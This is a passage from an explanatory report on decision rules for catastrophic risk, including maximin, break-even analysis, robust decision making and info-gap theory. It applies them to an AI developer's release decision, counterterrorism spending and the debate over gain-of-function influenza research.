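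Maximin gets more attention than the other rules because it seems suited to catastrophes. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in it, and argued that they would use maximin, choosing as if they might end up worst off.

Rawls thought maximin suitable only in unusual situations where people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept if they chose another option. According to Sunstein, Rawls called maximin "a maxim, a rule of thumb" and thought the case for it strongest when all three features are fully present.

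The developer's choice does not meet all three of Rawls's conditions. The probabilities may be unreliable, and $100 billion of damage may be unacceptable, but the developer surely cares about the $39.8 billion it would save by adding safeguards instead of withholding the model. If the model were worth only $1 billion, withholding it would lose $1 billion in both states, and Rawls's case would be much stronger. Minimax regret and Laplace's rule would then also favor withholding.

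The economist John Harsanyi (1975) defended expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the best average. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, he argued that maximin gives reasonable advice only when its choice is about as good by that standard, and that maximin is always wrong when the two disagree.

Harsanyi imagines somebody in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, while the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore rules out Chicago, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job is. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi called it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on unlikely disasters,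 however small a probability one gives them.

Sunstein replies that examples like the flight assume what is in dispute, because passengers know that crashes are rare, while maximin's defenders propose it for cases in which nobody knows the probability. Some economists say there are no such cases, because anyone who chooses acts as if they had assigned a probability. Sunstein accepts that people's choices reveal such numbers, but notes that the choices of his two Labrador retrievers do too, which doesn't show that the numbers are good enough to act on. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who asked whether anyone would act on a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000.

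Harsanyi's objection is very strong when people know that a disaster is very unlikely, while Sunstein's reply works only when they know almost nothing about its probability. Sunstein concedes that such uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, where officials can often say, for example, that a probability is between 1% and 5%. If an AI developer knows that much, maximin discards useful information.

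*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. Under ambiguity aversion, people who can't assign precise probabilities should assume unfavourable ones. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. A developer that withholds its model because of risk avoidance would still need some idea of how likely the bad outcomes are, unless it gave the worst case all of the weight.

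### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers and regulators often express similar ideas as a precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A 1998 statement from a conference at Wingspread, in the United States, goes further, saying that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment and that an activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

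In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to turn this idea into a decision rule. In an example that Sunstein quotes, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second if they had no idea of the probabilities. Gardiner recommends maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are realistic, and he thinks climate change meets these requirements. Deciding whether a threat is realistic still takes a rough judgement of likelihood, as did limiting the accidents considered for reactors to "credible" ones.

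Critics doubt both the conditions and the examples. Sunstein argues that cutting greenhouse gases fast enough to remove the worst case would raise energy prices and increase poverty, so people would care about what they had to give up. *There is no core to precaution*, a philosopher's reply to Gardiner, denies that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution and points to the varied practices of navigators.

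An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes, shows how unclear the cautious choice can be. A lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail because the lake will die regardless. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson sets the loss at 12 for the death of the lake and 5 for the harm to animals:

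| Option | Chemical saves lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 5 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 | 7 |

The worst loss is 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret recommends adding the chemical. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Others prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to the benefits people would miss out on.

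### When refraining is also dangerous

Maximin seemed cautious in the developer's example because withholding the model had a known, limited cost. Now suppose that the model could also help doctors or security staff stop an attack that had nothing to do with it, and that without the model this attack would do $100 billion of damage:

| Option | No attack | Attack using the model | Attack the model could stop |
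|---|---|---|---|
| Release unprotected | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.2 | 50.2 | 0.2 |
| Withhold | 40 | 40 | 140 |

Adding one scenario changed withholding from the option with the smallest worst loss to the one with the largest, so under maximin the developer now adds safeguards. If the attack in that scenario did less than $10.2 billion of damage, the worst loss from withholding would be below 50.2 and the developer would withhold the model again. The pandemic estimates described earlier often varied by a factor of ten or more, so the choice under maximin may depend on differences that the estimates can't establish.

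If the worst case is human extinction whether or not the developer releases the model, maximin cannot rank the two options. Choosing between them then requires judging which is more likely to lead to extinction, or comparing something other than their worst cases. Gardiner's version does not help either, because it applies only when the option maximin selects has an acceptable worst outcome.

The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes an old complaint about the precautionary principle, that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Defenders answer that the principle applies only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's argument for climate precautions relies on such an imbalance. Unnecessary precautions would waste money, but failing to take necessary ones could make the Earth almost uninhabitable.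 Whether AI is similar depends on how much good a withheld model would have done. A developer who dismisses that benefit as speculative but takes a possible attack seriously has already judged the attack more likely than the benefit.

### When a catastrophe warrants maximin

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off, but thinks it attractive in some cases. Eliminating a catastrophe makes sense when it is fairly likely, or so severe that even a tiny probability makes the expected loss large, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends that. The rule may add something when the losses have a heavy tail or when nobody can assign probabilities.

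In the 2024 article, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Both questions concern severity, so regulators may be able to answer them without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would lead a regulator to ban the technology, but one who can absorb a $10 million loss has good reason to allow it.

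By these tests, the developer in the first table shouldn't use maximin. Withholding the model instead of adding safeguards would save $10.2 billion if there were an attack and cost $39.8 billion if there weren't. But if an attack would do $5 trillion of damage even with safeguards, that $39.8 billion would be less than 1% of what withholding might save. Minimax regret and Laplace's rule would then also favour withholding. A large enough gap in severity can therefore lead several rules to the same choice, though a developer who put the chance of an attack at one in a million could still reasonably choose safeguards instead.

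Sunstein also warns against removing worst cases one at a time. For example, a society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still very bad dangers, some of them 90% likely. It could remove any one of the 40 at a high cost. Under maximin, it would spend its money on the catastrophes first and might have none left for the harms that were almost certain to happen. Removing a technology early might also prevent what he calls "miracles", very large benefits that are as hard to predict as disasters. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he names AI as a possible case. He leaves the hardest choices to judgement because decision theory does not settle them.

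### A range of probabilities

Between knowing a probability and knowing nothing, a developer may be able to give a range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a rule for this in the 1980s. The decision-maker works out each option's expected result for every probability in the range, records the worst, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. With losses, and with *p* as the probability of an attack, that means choosing the option with the smallest value of:

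maximum over the range of [p × loss in an attack + (1 − p) × loss without one]

If the probability of an attack is between 0.1% and 2%, the expected loss in the first table runs from $0.1 billion to $2 billion for an unprotected release and from $0.25 billion to $1.2 billion with safeguards. Withholding always costs $40 billion. The developer adds safeguards because that option has the lowest maximum expected loss. If the range contains just one probability, the rule is the same as expected utility. If it runs from 0 to 100%, the rule is the same as maximin.

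Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on people's preferences, much as Milnor did for the older rules. One of their conditions is uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and somebody is indifferent between betting on red and on black. If they let a coin toss choose the colour, their chance of winning is exactly half, whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler require them to like this mixture at least as much as either bet. They also require that mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome doesn't change which one a person prefers. Together with more standard conditions, the two requirements imply that the person acts as though they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by the least favourable one. In all but trivial cases, their preferences determine the set uniquely.

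The rule avoids the worst faults of the older ones. If the highest plausible probability of an attack is one in a billion, the developer releases the model unprotected. Adding the medical supplies doesn't affect the other options, and neither does dividing attacks into four kinds, provided their combined probability range stays the same. The rule also accounts for safeguards that stop attacks. If the chance of an attempt is between 0.1% and 2%, safeguards that stop 99% of attempts and cost $0.2 billion reduce the largest expected loss from $2 billion to $0.22 billion.

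However, the rule gives the most pessimistic estimate all the influence. In the first table, only the top of the range affects the choice, so lowering the bottom from 0.1% to one in a million would change nothing. If 19 advisers put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, one puts it at 90%, and the developer includes all their answers in the range, the expected loss is $45.2 billion for release with safeguards and $40 billion for withholding, so the developer withholds the model. If it left out the 90% answer, it would release the model without safeguards. The rule can also use different probabilities for different options. It uses the highest chance of an attack for the releases and the lowest for the medical supplies, because the supplies lose most when there is no attack.

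Somebody still has to set the range. The middle half of the forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.005% to 1%, is an example of such a range, although it covers all possible causes and not just one developer's model. With these figures, the largest expected loss is $1 billion for an unprotected release and $0.7 billion with safeguards, so the developer adds safeguards even though the range is wide. The choice depends only on whether the highest estimate exceeds the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth its cost. For the safeguards in the first table, that probability is 0.4%, so a developer whose highest estimate was 0.3% would release the model unprotected. Robust decision making avoids choosing one range by testing options across many possible futures, but the analyst must still decide which futures to include.

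## At what likelihood would a precaution be worth its cost?

Analysts who can't estimate the probability of an attack can still work out how probable it would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself. Economists call this break-even analysis. Suppose an attack would do damage L, a precaution costs C a year, and the precaution prevents a share e of the expected damage. If the probability of an attack is p a year, the precaution saves e × p × L a year on average. It is worth its cost when that saving is larger than C, so the break-even probability is:

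p* = C / (e × L)

The AI developer in the earlier tables could spend $0.2 billion on safeguards that halve the damage from a $100 billion attack. If that pays for one year of safeguards, p* is 0.2 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.4% a year. The developer then only needs to judge whether an attack is more or less likely than 0.4% a year, rather than forecast its exact likelihood.

By the same formula, withholding the model is better than adding safeguards only if p is above 79.6%, which matches the weight on the worst case under Hurwicz's rule. Both break-even probabilities fall as L rises:

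| Damage from an attack without safeguards | Safeguards are better than unprotected release above | Withholding is better than safeguards above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 4% | Never |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | 79.6% |
| $1 trillion | 0.04% | 8% |
| $10 trillion | 0.004% | 0.8% |

An estimate of L that is ten times too low makes p* ten times too high. For a pandemic, an analyst may therefore know p* only to within a factor of ten, but forecasters disagree far more than that about likelihood.

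The formula treats a precaution that stops half of all attacks the same as one that halves the damage from each. Break-even analysis can therefore count the benefit of DNA screening, which a severity-only analysis cannot. But it requires estimating e, which may be nearly as hard as estimating p when the precaution is untested. If the developer's safeguards prevented 5% of the damage instead of 50%, p* would be 4%.

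### Break-even analysis in American regulation

US agencies generally have to show that the benefits of a major regulation justify its costs. When an agency can't quantify important benefits, the White House budget office tells it to ask how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. That guidance dates from 2003, and the government restored it in January 2025 after a short-lived revision.

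Agencies often use the method for terrorism. Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) lists a Coast Guard proposal to check port workers' identity cards with electronic readers, at a cost of $26.5 million a year. The Coast Guard put the average loss from a successful attack at about $3.5 billion, so the readers would pay for themselves by preventing one attack every 130.9 years, which is a probability of 0.76% a year.

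The Department of Homeland Security did the same in 2011 for a proposal to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that terrorists have used in bombs. It estimated the losses from an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, at $1.35 billion. The controls would cost $95.5 million a year, so they would have to prevent one such attack every 14.1 years to break even. The United States had suffered one bombing of that kind in the previous sixteen years, a rate too close to the break-even rate to settle whether the controls were worth their cost.

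In November 2024 the US Transportation Security Administration proposed cybersecurity rules for pipelines, railways and some bus companies. It estimated that they would cost about $308 million a year and concluded that preventing a few significant incidents, or a single very damaging one, would outweigh this cost. Preventing one $3.1 billion incident every ten years would be enough. The cost may be an overestimate, because many companies already follow similar temporary orders.

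Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, defends the method as a reasonable way to decide when numbers are missing. He thinks it is most useful when an agency can set a lower or upper limit on the benefit. The agency should act if even the lowest defensible benefit exceeds the cost, and should not act if even the highest falls short. Agencies can also base these limits on harms that already have a dollar value. For example, preventing a nonfatal injury can't plausibly be worth more than the $9 million that agencies then used for a statistical life.

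If an agency has neither limits nor comparisons, it can still state the assumptions under which a rule would be worthwhile. Critics object that this gives the agency no reason to act or to refrain. Sunstein accepts much of this objection but replies that publishing the assumptions lets other people challenge them and lets the agency check them as evidence arrives. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomed the spread of break-even analysis as long as it did not divert effort from measuring the benefits.

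The choice of units can also mislead. The Justice Department calculated that one part of a rule on accessible toilets would break even if disabled people valued each use at about $2.20. That sounds small, but Sunstein points out that at $2 a visit, an employee who made 600 visits a year would have to value the change at $1,200 a year. Similarly, one attack every 131 years sounds rarer than 0.76% a year, though they are the same rate.

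### Spending against terrorism

A political scientist and a civil engineer applied the same arithmetic to all the money the United States had added to domestic security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, put the increase at $75 billion a year and assumed that it had removed 45% of the risk. They valued the damage from an attack like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 at $100 million, which they considered a high estimate. The break-even rate is then:

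$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year

In other words, more than four such attacks would have had to succeed every day without the extra spending. A figure above one is a yearly rate rather than a probability, but the reasoning is the same.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, repeated the calculation with a 50% reduction in risk. They also did it for the FBI's counter-terrorism budget of about $3 billion, assuming that the FBI removed 90% of the risk. Their assumptions give these break-even rates:

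| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Rate needed for the $75 billion increase | Rate needed for the FBI's $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 33 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
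| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

Mueller and Stewart compared these rates with the record. In the twelve years after September 2001, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States, and the attackers killed 19 people. Some plots were as small as putting a grenade in a shopping-centre bin. They concluded that the $75 billion was not good value, but that some people might reasonably think the FBI's budget was.

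Those 54 cases happened while the extra security was in place, so they understate what would have happened without it. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were few plots even in the first months, before the new measures took effect, and that a determined terrorist could always have chosen an unprotected target. Their conclusion about ordinary bombings holds either way, because the break-even rate is hundreds of times higher than any rate on record. There is no such record for a nuclear bomb, so it is unclear whether the break-even rate of one attack every 33 years is higher or lower than the real rate would be.

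Mueller and Stewart say that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing one, not on general protection, and the formula supports them. The table assumes that the $75 billion would halve the risk of a nuclear attack, but airport screening and guards at public buildings would do little to stop one. If the spending cut that risk by just 1%, it would break even only if there would otherwise be three nuclear attacks every two years. An analyst who takes L from the worst scenario therefore has to take e from it too.

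They also criticise the Department of Homeland Security for neglecting probability. The department had often scored possible targets by adding a score of up to 80 for vulnerability and consequences to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A vulnerable and important target could therefore qualify for protection even if the likelihood of an attack was zero. Multiplying the two scores, as the break-even formula does, would give that target a total of zero.

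### When the answer settles a choice

Break-even analysis settles a choice when p* lies well outside the range of estimates people defend. Suppose a government programme could halve the chance of an outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the programme cost $5 million a year, p* would be 0.001%. Every forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey gave a large outbreak in 2028 a higher probability than that, so they could all support the programme without agreeing on the probability.

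If the programme cost $200 million, p* would be 0.04%. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the forecasters would disagree about whether to pay. At $10 billion, p* would be 2%, and at least three-quarters of them would reject the programme. Rejecting it at $10 billion would be a less secure decision than approving it at $5 million, because $1 trillion is close to the least damage such an outbreak would do. A larger loss would lower p*, which could reverse the rejection but would only strengthen the case for the $5 million programme.

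Planners can sometimes avoid the dispute over likelihood by making the precaution cheaper, which may be easier than persuading the forecasters to agree. If planners cut the cost from $200 million to $20 million, p* would fall to 0.004%, and at least three-quarters of the forecasters would support the precaution.

Sunstein gives a banking example in which the method fails. A rule to prevent a financial crisis might cost between $300 million and $5 billion a year, and estimates of the damage from a crisis run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. To pay for itself, the rule would have to cut the yearly chance of a crisis by somewhere between 0.0006 and 3.3 percentage points. Few estimates of the rule's effect would fall outside a range that wide. Sunstein accepts that regulators may have to choose without a calculation in such cases, which he hopes are rare.

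### When the possible harm is enormous

As L grows, p* approaches zero. If an attack could do $10 quadrillion of damage, the developer's $0.2 billion safeguards would be worth their cost at a yearly probability of one in 25 million. Nobody could show that the real probability is lower than that, so assuming a large enough catastrophe seems to justify almost any precaution.

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that an infinite reward makes it worth betting that God exists. In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life.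 Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion.

Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The trade breaks even if the mugger has a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of delivering. Pascal thinks the chance is 100 times higher, so his expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet. If he had given a lower probability, the mugger could have offered more.

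One reply is that Pascal should have kept lowering his estimate as the offers grew, as he did when the mugger was promising money. Each time L rises tenfold, p* falls tenfold, so a larger scenario strengthens the case for a precaution only if its real probability falls less than tenfold. In the historical epidemics that Marani and colleagues studied, a tenfold rise in intensity cut the probability only to about a fifth. The deadliest epidemics therefore justify more spending than moderate ones, at least until the toll nears the size of the world's population. There is no comparable record for estimating how likely the mugger is to keep his promises.

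Another reply is that equally tiny probabilities favor the opposite choice. A stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, and a withheld AI model might have prevented a catastrophe. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected value calculations.

If we ignore any probability below a cutoff such as one in a million a year, as some people would, we can overlook a larger risk just by dividing it up. If 10,000 laboratories each had a 0.9-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic in a given year, every laboratory would be below the cutoff, but the combined chance would be about 0.9%.

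*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic in Pascal's mugging with tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions affect the long-term future of humanity. Most published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are not this small. Even assuming slow AI progress, the median forecast of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08%. People may doubt that figure, but the case for precautions doesn't rely on odds of one in a quadrillion.

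### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in 2009 while studying climate change. He asked how much people should give up now to be sure of having a little more in a future that might be disastrous. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to somebody who has less, and that its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption is c = exp(y), the value of an extra dollar is proportional to exp(−ηy), where η measures how quickly it rises as people get poorer. If y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average value is finite:

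E[exp(−ηy)] = exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2)

But people have to estimate σ from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate replaces the bell curve with one whose tails shrink only as a power of y. Since exp(−ηy) grows exponentially as y falls, its average becomes infinite. People should then be willing to give up almost everything they have for a slightly safer future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

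William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be heavy enough, and people have to place an unlimited value on avoiding near-zero consumption. Their behaviour suggests they don't. With η = 2, somebody would give up half their income to remove a one-in-a-million chance of their consumption falling to a millionth of its normal level, but at the usual value of a statistical life, Americans would pay only about $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death.

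Setting a minimum for consumption makes the average finite again, but the answer then depends on the minimum. If consumption could not fall below 1% of its normal level, the same person would give up only about 0.01% of their income. Weitzman accepted that a minimum removes the infinity but objected that nobody knows where to set it.

For an AI catastrophe, an analyst could cap L at the death of everyone alive. At the income-adjusted value of a statistical life, 8.2 billion deaths come to about $14 quadrillion. Withholding a $40 billion model would be worthwhile if it removed at least a one-in-350,000 chance of that outcome. If rivals released similar models anyway, and withholding this one removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability p* would be about 0.3%. People can reasonably argue over that figure, whereas without a cap any cost would seem justified. The cap is also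 disputed because some people would count the generations who would never be born. Including a thousand times as many future people as are alive today would make p* about a thousand times lower.

### Testing a plan across thousands of futures

So far p has been the only unknown, with C, e and L fixed. Most real decisions have many unknowns at once. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, extends the break-even search to all of them. Analysts follow four steps:

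1. They list the options and decide what would count as failure.
2. They run each option through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of the unknowns. Each combination is called a future.
3. They search the results for a few simple conditions that account for most of the failures.
4. They revise the option so that it copes with those conditions, and test it again.

If there is only one unknown, the third step is to find p*. If p, e and L are all unknown, it is to find the combinations for which p × e × L is less than C.

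Lempert and his colleague David Groves used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan relied on using more recycled water and groundwater. Lempert and Groves tested the plan against futures that varied the climate, the demand for water and the success of the agency's projects. In their results, published in 2010, the plan became very expensive when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground.

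They then tested a version in which the agency would monitor its supplies and invest more if it saw a shortage coming. This eliminated 72% of the high-cost futures. Keeping the monitoring and expanding underground storage and recycling sooner eliminated more than 80%. The agency could therefore improve the plan without agreeing on a rainfall forecast.

It still helps to know whether the conditions for failure are realistic. In a larger study, published in 2013, RAND and the US Bureau of Reclamation tested the management of the Colorado River in 23,508 futures. Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was vulnerable if the flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year overall and less than 13 million over eight consecutive years. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. The river had averaged about 15 million acre-feet a year over the previous century, but only about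 12 million from 2000 to 2014. Planners could see from this record that they should prepare for those conditions, without estimating a probability, but they would have no such record for AI-enabled attacks.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a different method called info-gap decision theory. The analyst starts with a best estimate, sets a minimum acceptable result, and asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option fell below that minimum. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

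Suppose the developer's best estimate of the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, and it wants to keep its expected loss below $1 billion. An unprotected release meets that requirement as long as the chance is below 1%, ten times the estimate. A release with safeguards meets it up to 1.6%, sixteen times the estimate, so it is more robust to error in the estimate. If the developer wanted an expected loss below $0.3 billion, the unprotected release would be more robust, because it would meet the requirement up to 0.3% and the release with safeguards only up to 0.2%. The two are equally robust when the requirement is $0.4 billion, because both meet it up to 0.4%, the break-even probability.

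Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, argues that info-gap is a form of maximin, since it ranks options by their worst result within a given distance of the estimate. He also objects that it searches outward from an estimate that may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose planners guess that a new virus has an R0 of 2, though it could be anything from 1 to 8. One vaccination plan is acceptable if R0 is between 1.5 and 2.5. Another is too costly for a mild outbreak but acceptable if R0 is between 1.7 and 8. Info-gap ranks the first plan higher because it stays acceptable if the estimate is off by up to 0.5 in either direction, while the second becomes unacceptable if R0 is more than 0.3 below the estimate.

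Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires a known worst case, whereas info-gap puts no limit on how wrong the estimate could be and requires only an acceptable result. The two methods do need different inputs from the analyst, but that doesn't answer the objection about the starting point. Info-gap is more convincing when the best estimate rests on good evidence, which nobody has for the likelihood of an AI-enabled attack.

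### Probabilities hidden in the ranges

Robust decision making doesn't depend on a best estimate, but analysts still choose the range of each unknown and how to sample it. Suppose they test the developer's safeguards in simulated futures where the yearly chance of an attack runs from 0.001% to 10%. If they spread the futures evenly over that range, the safeguards are worth their cost in 96% of them. If they spread the futures evenly over powers of ten, so that 0.001% to 0.01% gets as many as 1% to 10%, the safeguards are worth their cost in 35%.

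Reading those percentages as the chance that the safeguards will prove worthwhile assumes that every future is equally likely, as Laplace's rule does. The 72% in the Inland Empire study is likewise a share of the futures that Lempert and Groves chose to model, not a 72% cut in the probability of high costs.

The conditions under which the safeguards fail are more reliable than the counts of failures, because the conditions don't change with the sampling. With either method, the safeguards cost more than they save when the yearly chance of an attack is below 0.4%. The developer still has to judge whether the real chance is that low. If the range of chances sampled had stopped at 0.3%, the safeguards would have looked like a waste of money in every future.

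## What has pathogen research shown about rules defined by severity?

Biologists sometimes make viruses more dangerous to study them. They have never agreed on how likely such a virus is to escape from a laboratory, and the US government has rewritten its rules for funding this work several times since 2014. Under the newest rules, from July 2026, a project's approval depends mainly on what it could produce and how much harm that could do.

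### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 seldom passes between people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations would let the virus spread, so that health officials could look for them in wild strains.

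People usually call such work gain-of-function research, a very broad term that the Congressional Research Service (2022) applies to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) covers a much narrower group of experiments, those meant to create new microbes that would probably be both deadly to people and easy to pass on.

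They took the likelihood of an accident from laboratory records. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Published models put the chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak at 5% to 60%, so the yearly chance that a laboratory would cause a pandemic was:

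0.2% × (5% to 60%) = roughly 0.01% to 0.1%

For severity, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of them:

7 billion × (24% to 38%) × (1% to 60%) = roughly 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths

In 2015, Lipsitch and Inglesby corrected the article's original range of 2 million to 1.4 billion. Multiplying the two low figures gives 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.6 million.

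### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of a viral infection below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He then reduced it by a combined factor of ten for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs, by 65% for vaccination, and by 80% for antiviral drugs after an exposure. For a laboratory of ten people, he estimated about one infection in a million years.

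Fouchier also lowered the estimated 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people. He calculated that an escape would happen less than once every 33 billion years.

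| Quantity | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an infection in one laboratory | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic from one laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% | One in 400 billion to one in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 20 million to 1.6 billion | No figure given | Perhaps 10-fold to 600-fold |

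The last entry is a rough estimate, because Fouchier criticised the death toll without replacing it. He argued that a ferret-adapted virus would spread less well between people, and that the true fatality rate of H5N1 could be orders of magnitude below 60% because mild cases go unrecorded. If the rate were 0.1% and the virus infected the same share of people as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, about 2 million would die, a tenth of their lowest estimate and about a 600th of their highest. The two sides disagreed widely about severity, but far more about likelihood. Even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would add only about one expected death every 20 years at Fouchier's highest escape rate.

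### The replies

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, first objected to the statistics. If no events occur in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a rate that high would produce no events about 5% of the time. With 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had used. They also called the tenfold reduction for better equipment and the hundredfold reduction for quarantine arbitrary, and thought that drugs and vaccines together would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

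Four round numbers account for most of the gap between the two sides' estimates. Fouchier divided the risk by 10, 100, 100 and 2, which together lower it 200,000-fold. He gave reasons for these factors but had no direct measurements of any of them. Without them, the estimates would have been about 200-fold apart.

Quarantine and antiviral drugs also help only if somebody notices the exposure. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent anthrax, Ebola or H5N1 material out of high-containment laboratories without realising it was dangerous. Precautions in the original laboratories could not protect the people who received it.

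Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's argument that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be larger. If there were a 1% chance that Fouchier had made such a mistake, and the yearly risk in that case were 0.01%, the overall risk would be about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his highest figure.

Finally, they argued that if ferret-adapted viruses are often harmless to people, the experiments are less dangerous, but health officials also learn less from them about which wild strains to fear. Fouchier had once said that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

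Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted Fouchier's rate of infection and still found the risk too high. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, considered 30 laboratories working for ten years. If each has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an infection, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(30 × 10) = 0.03%

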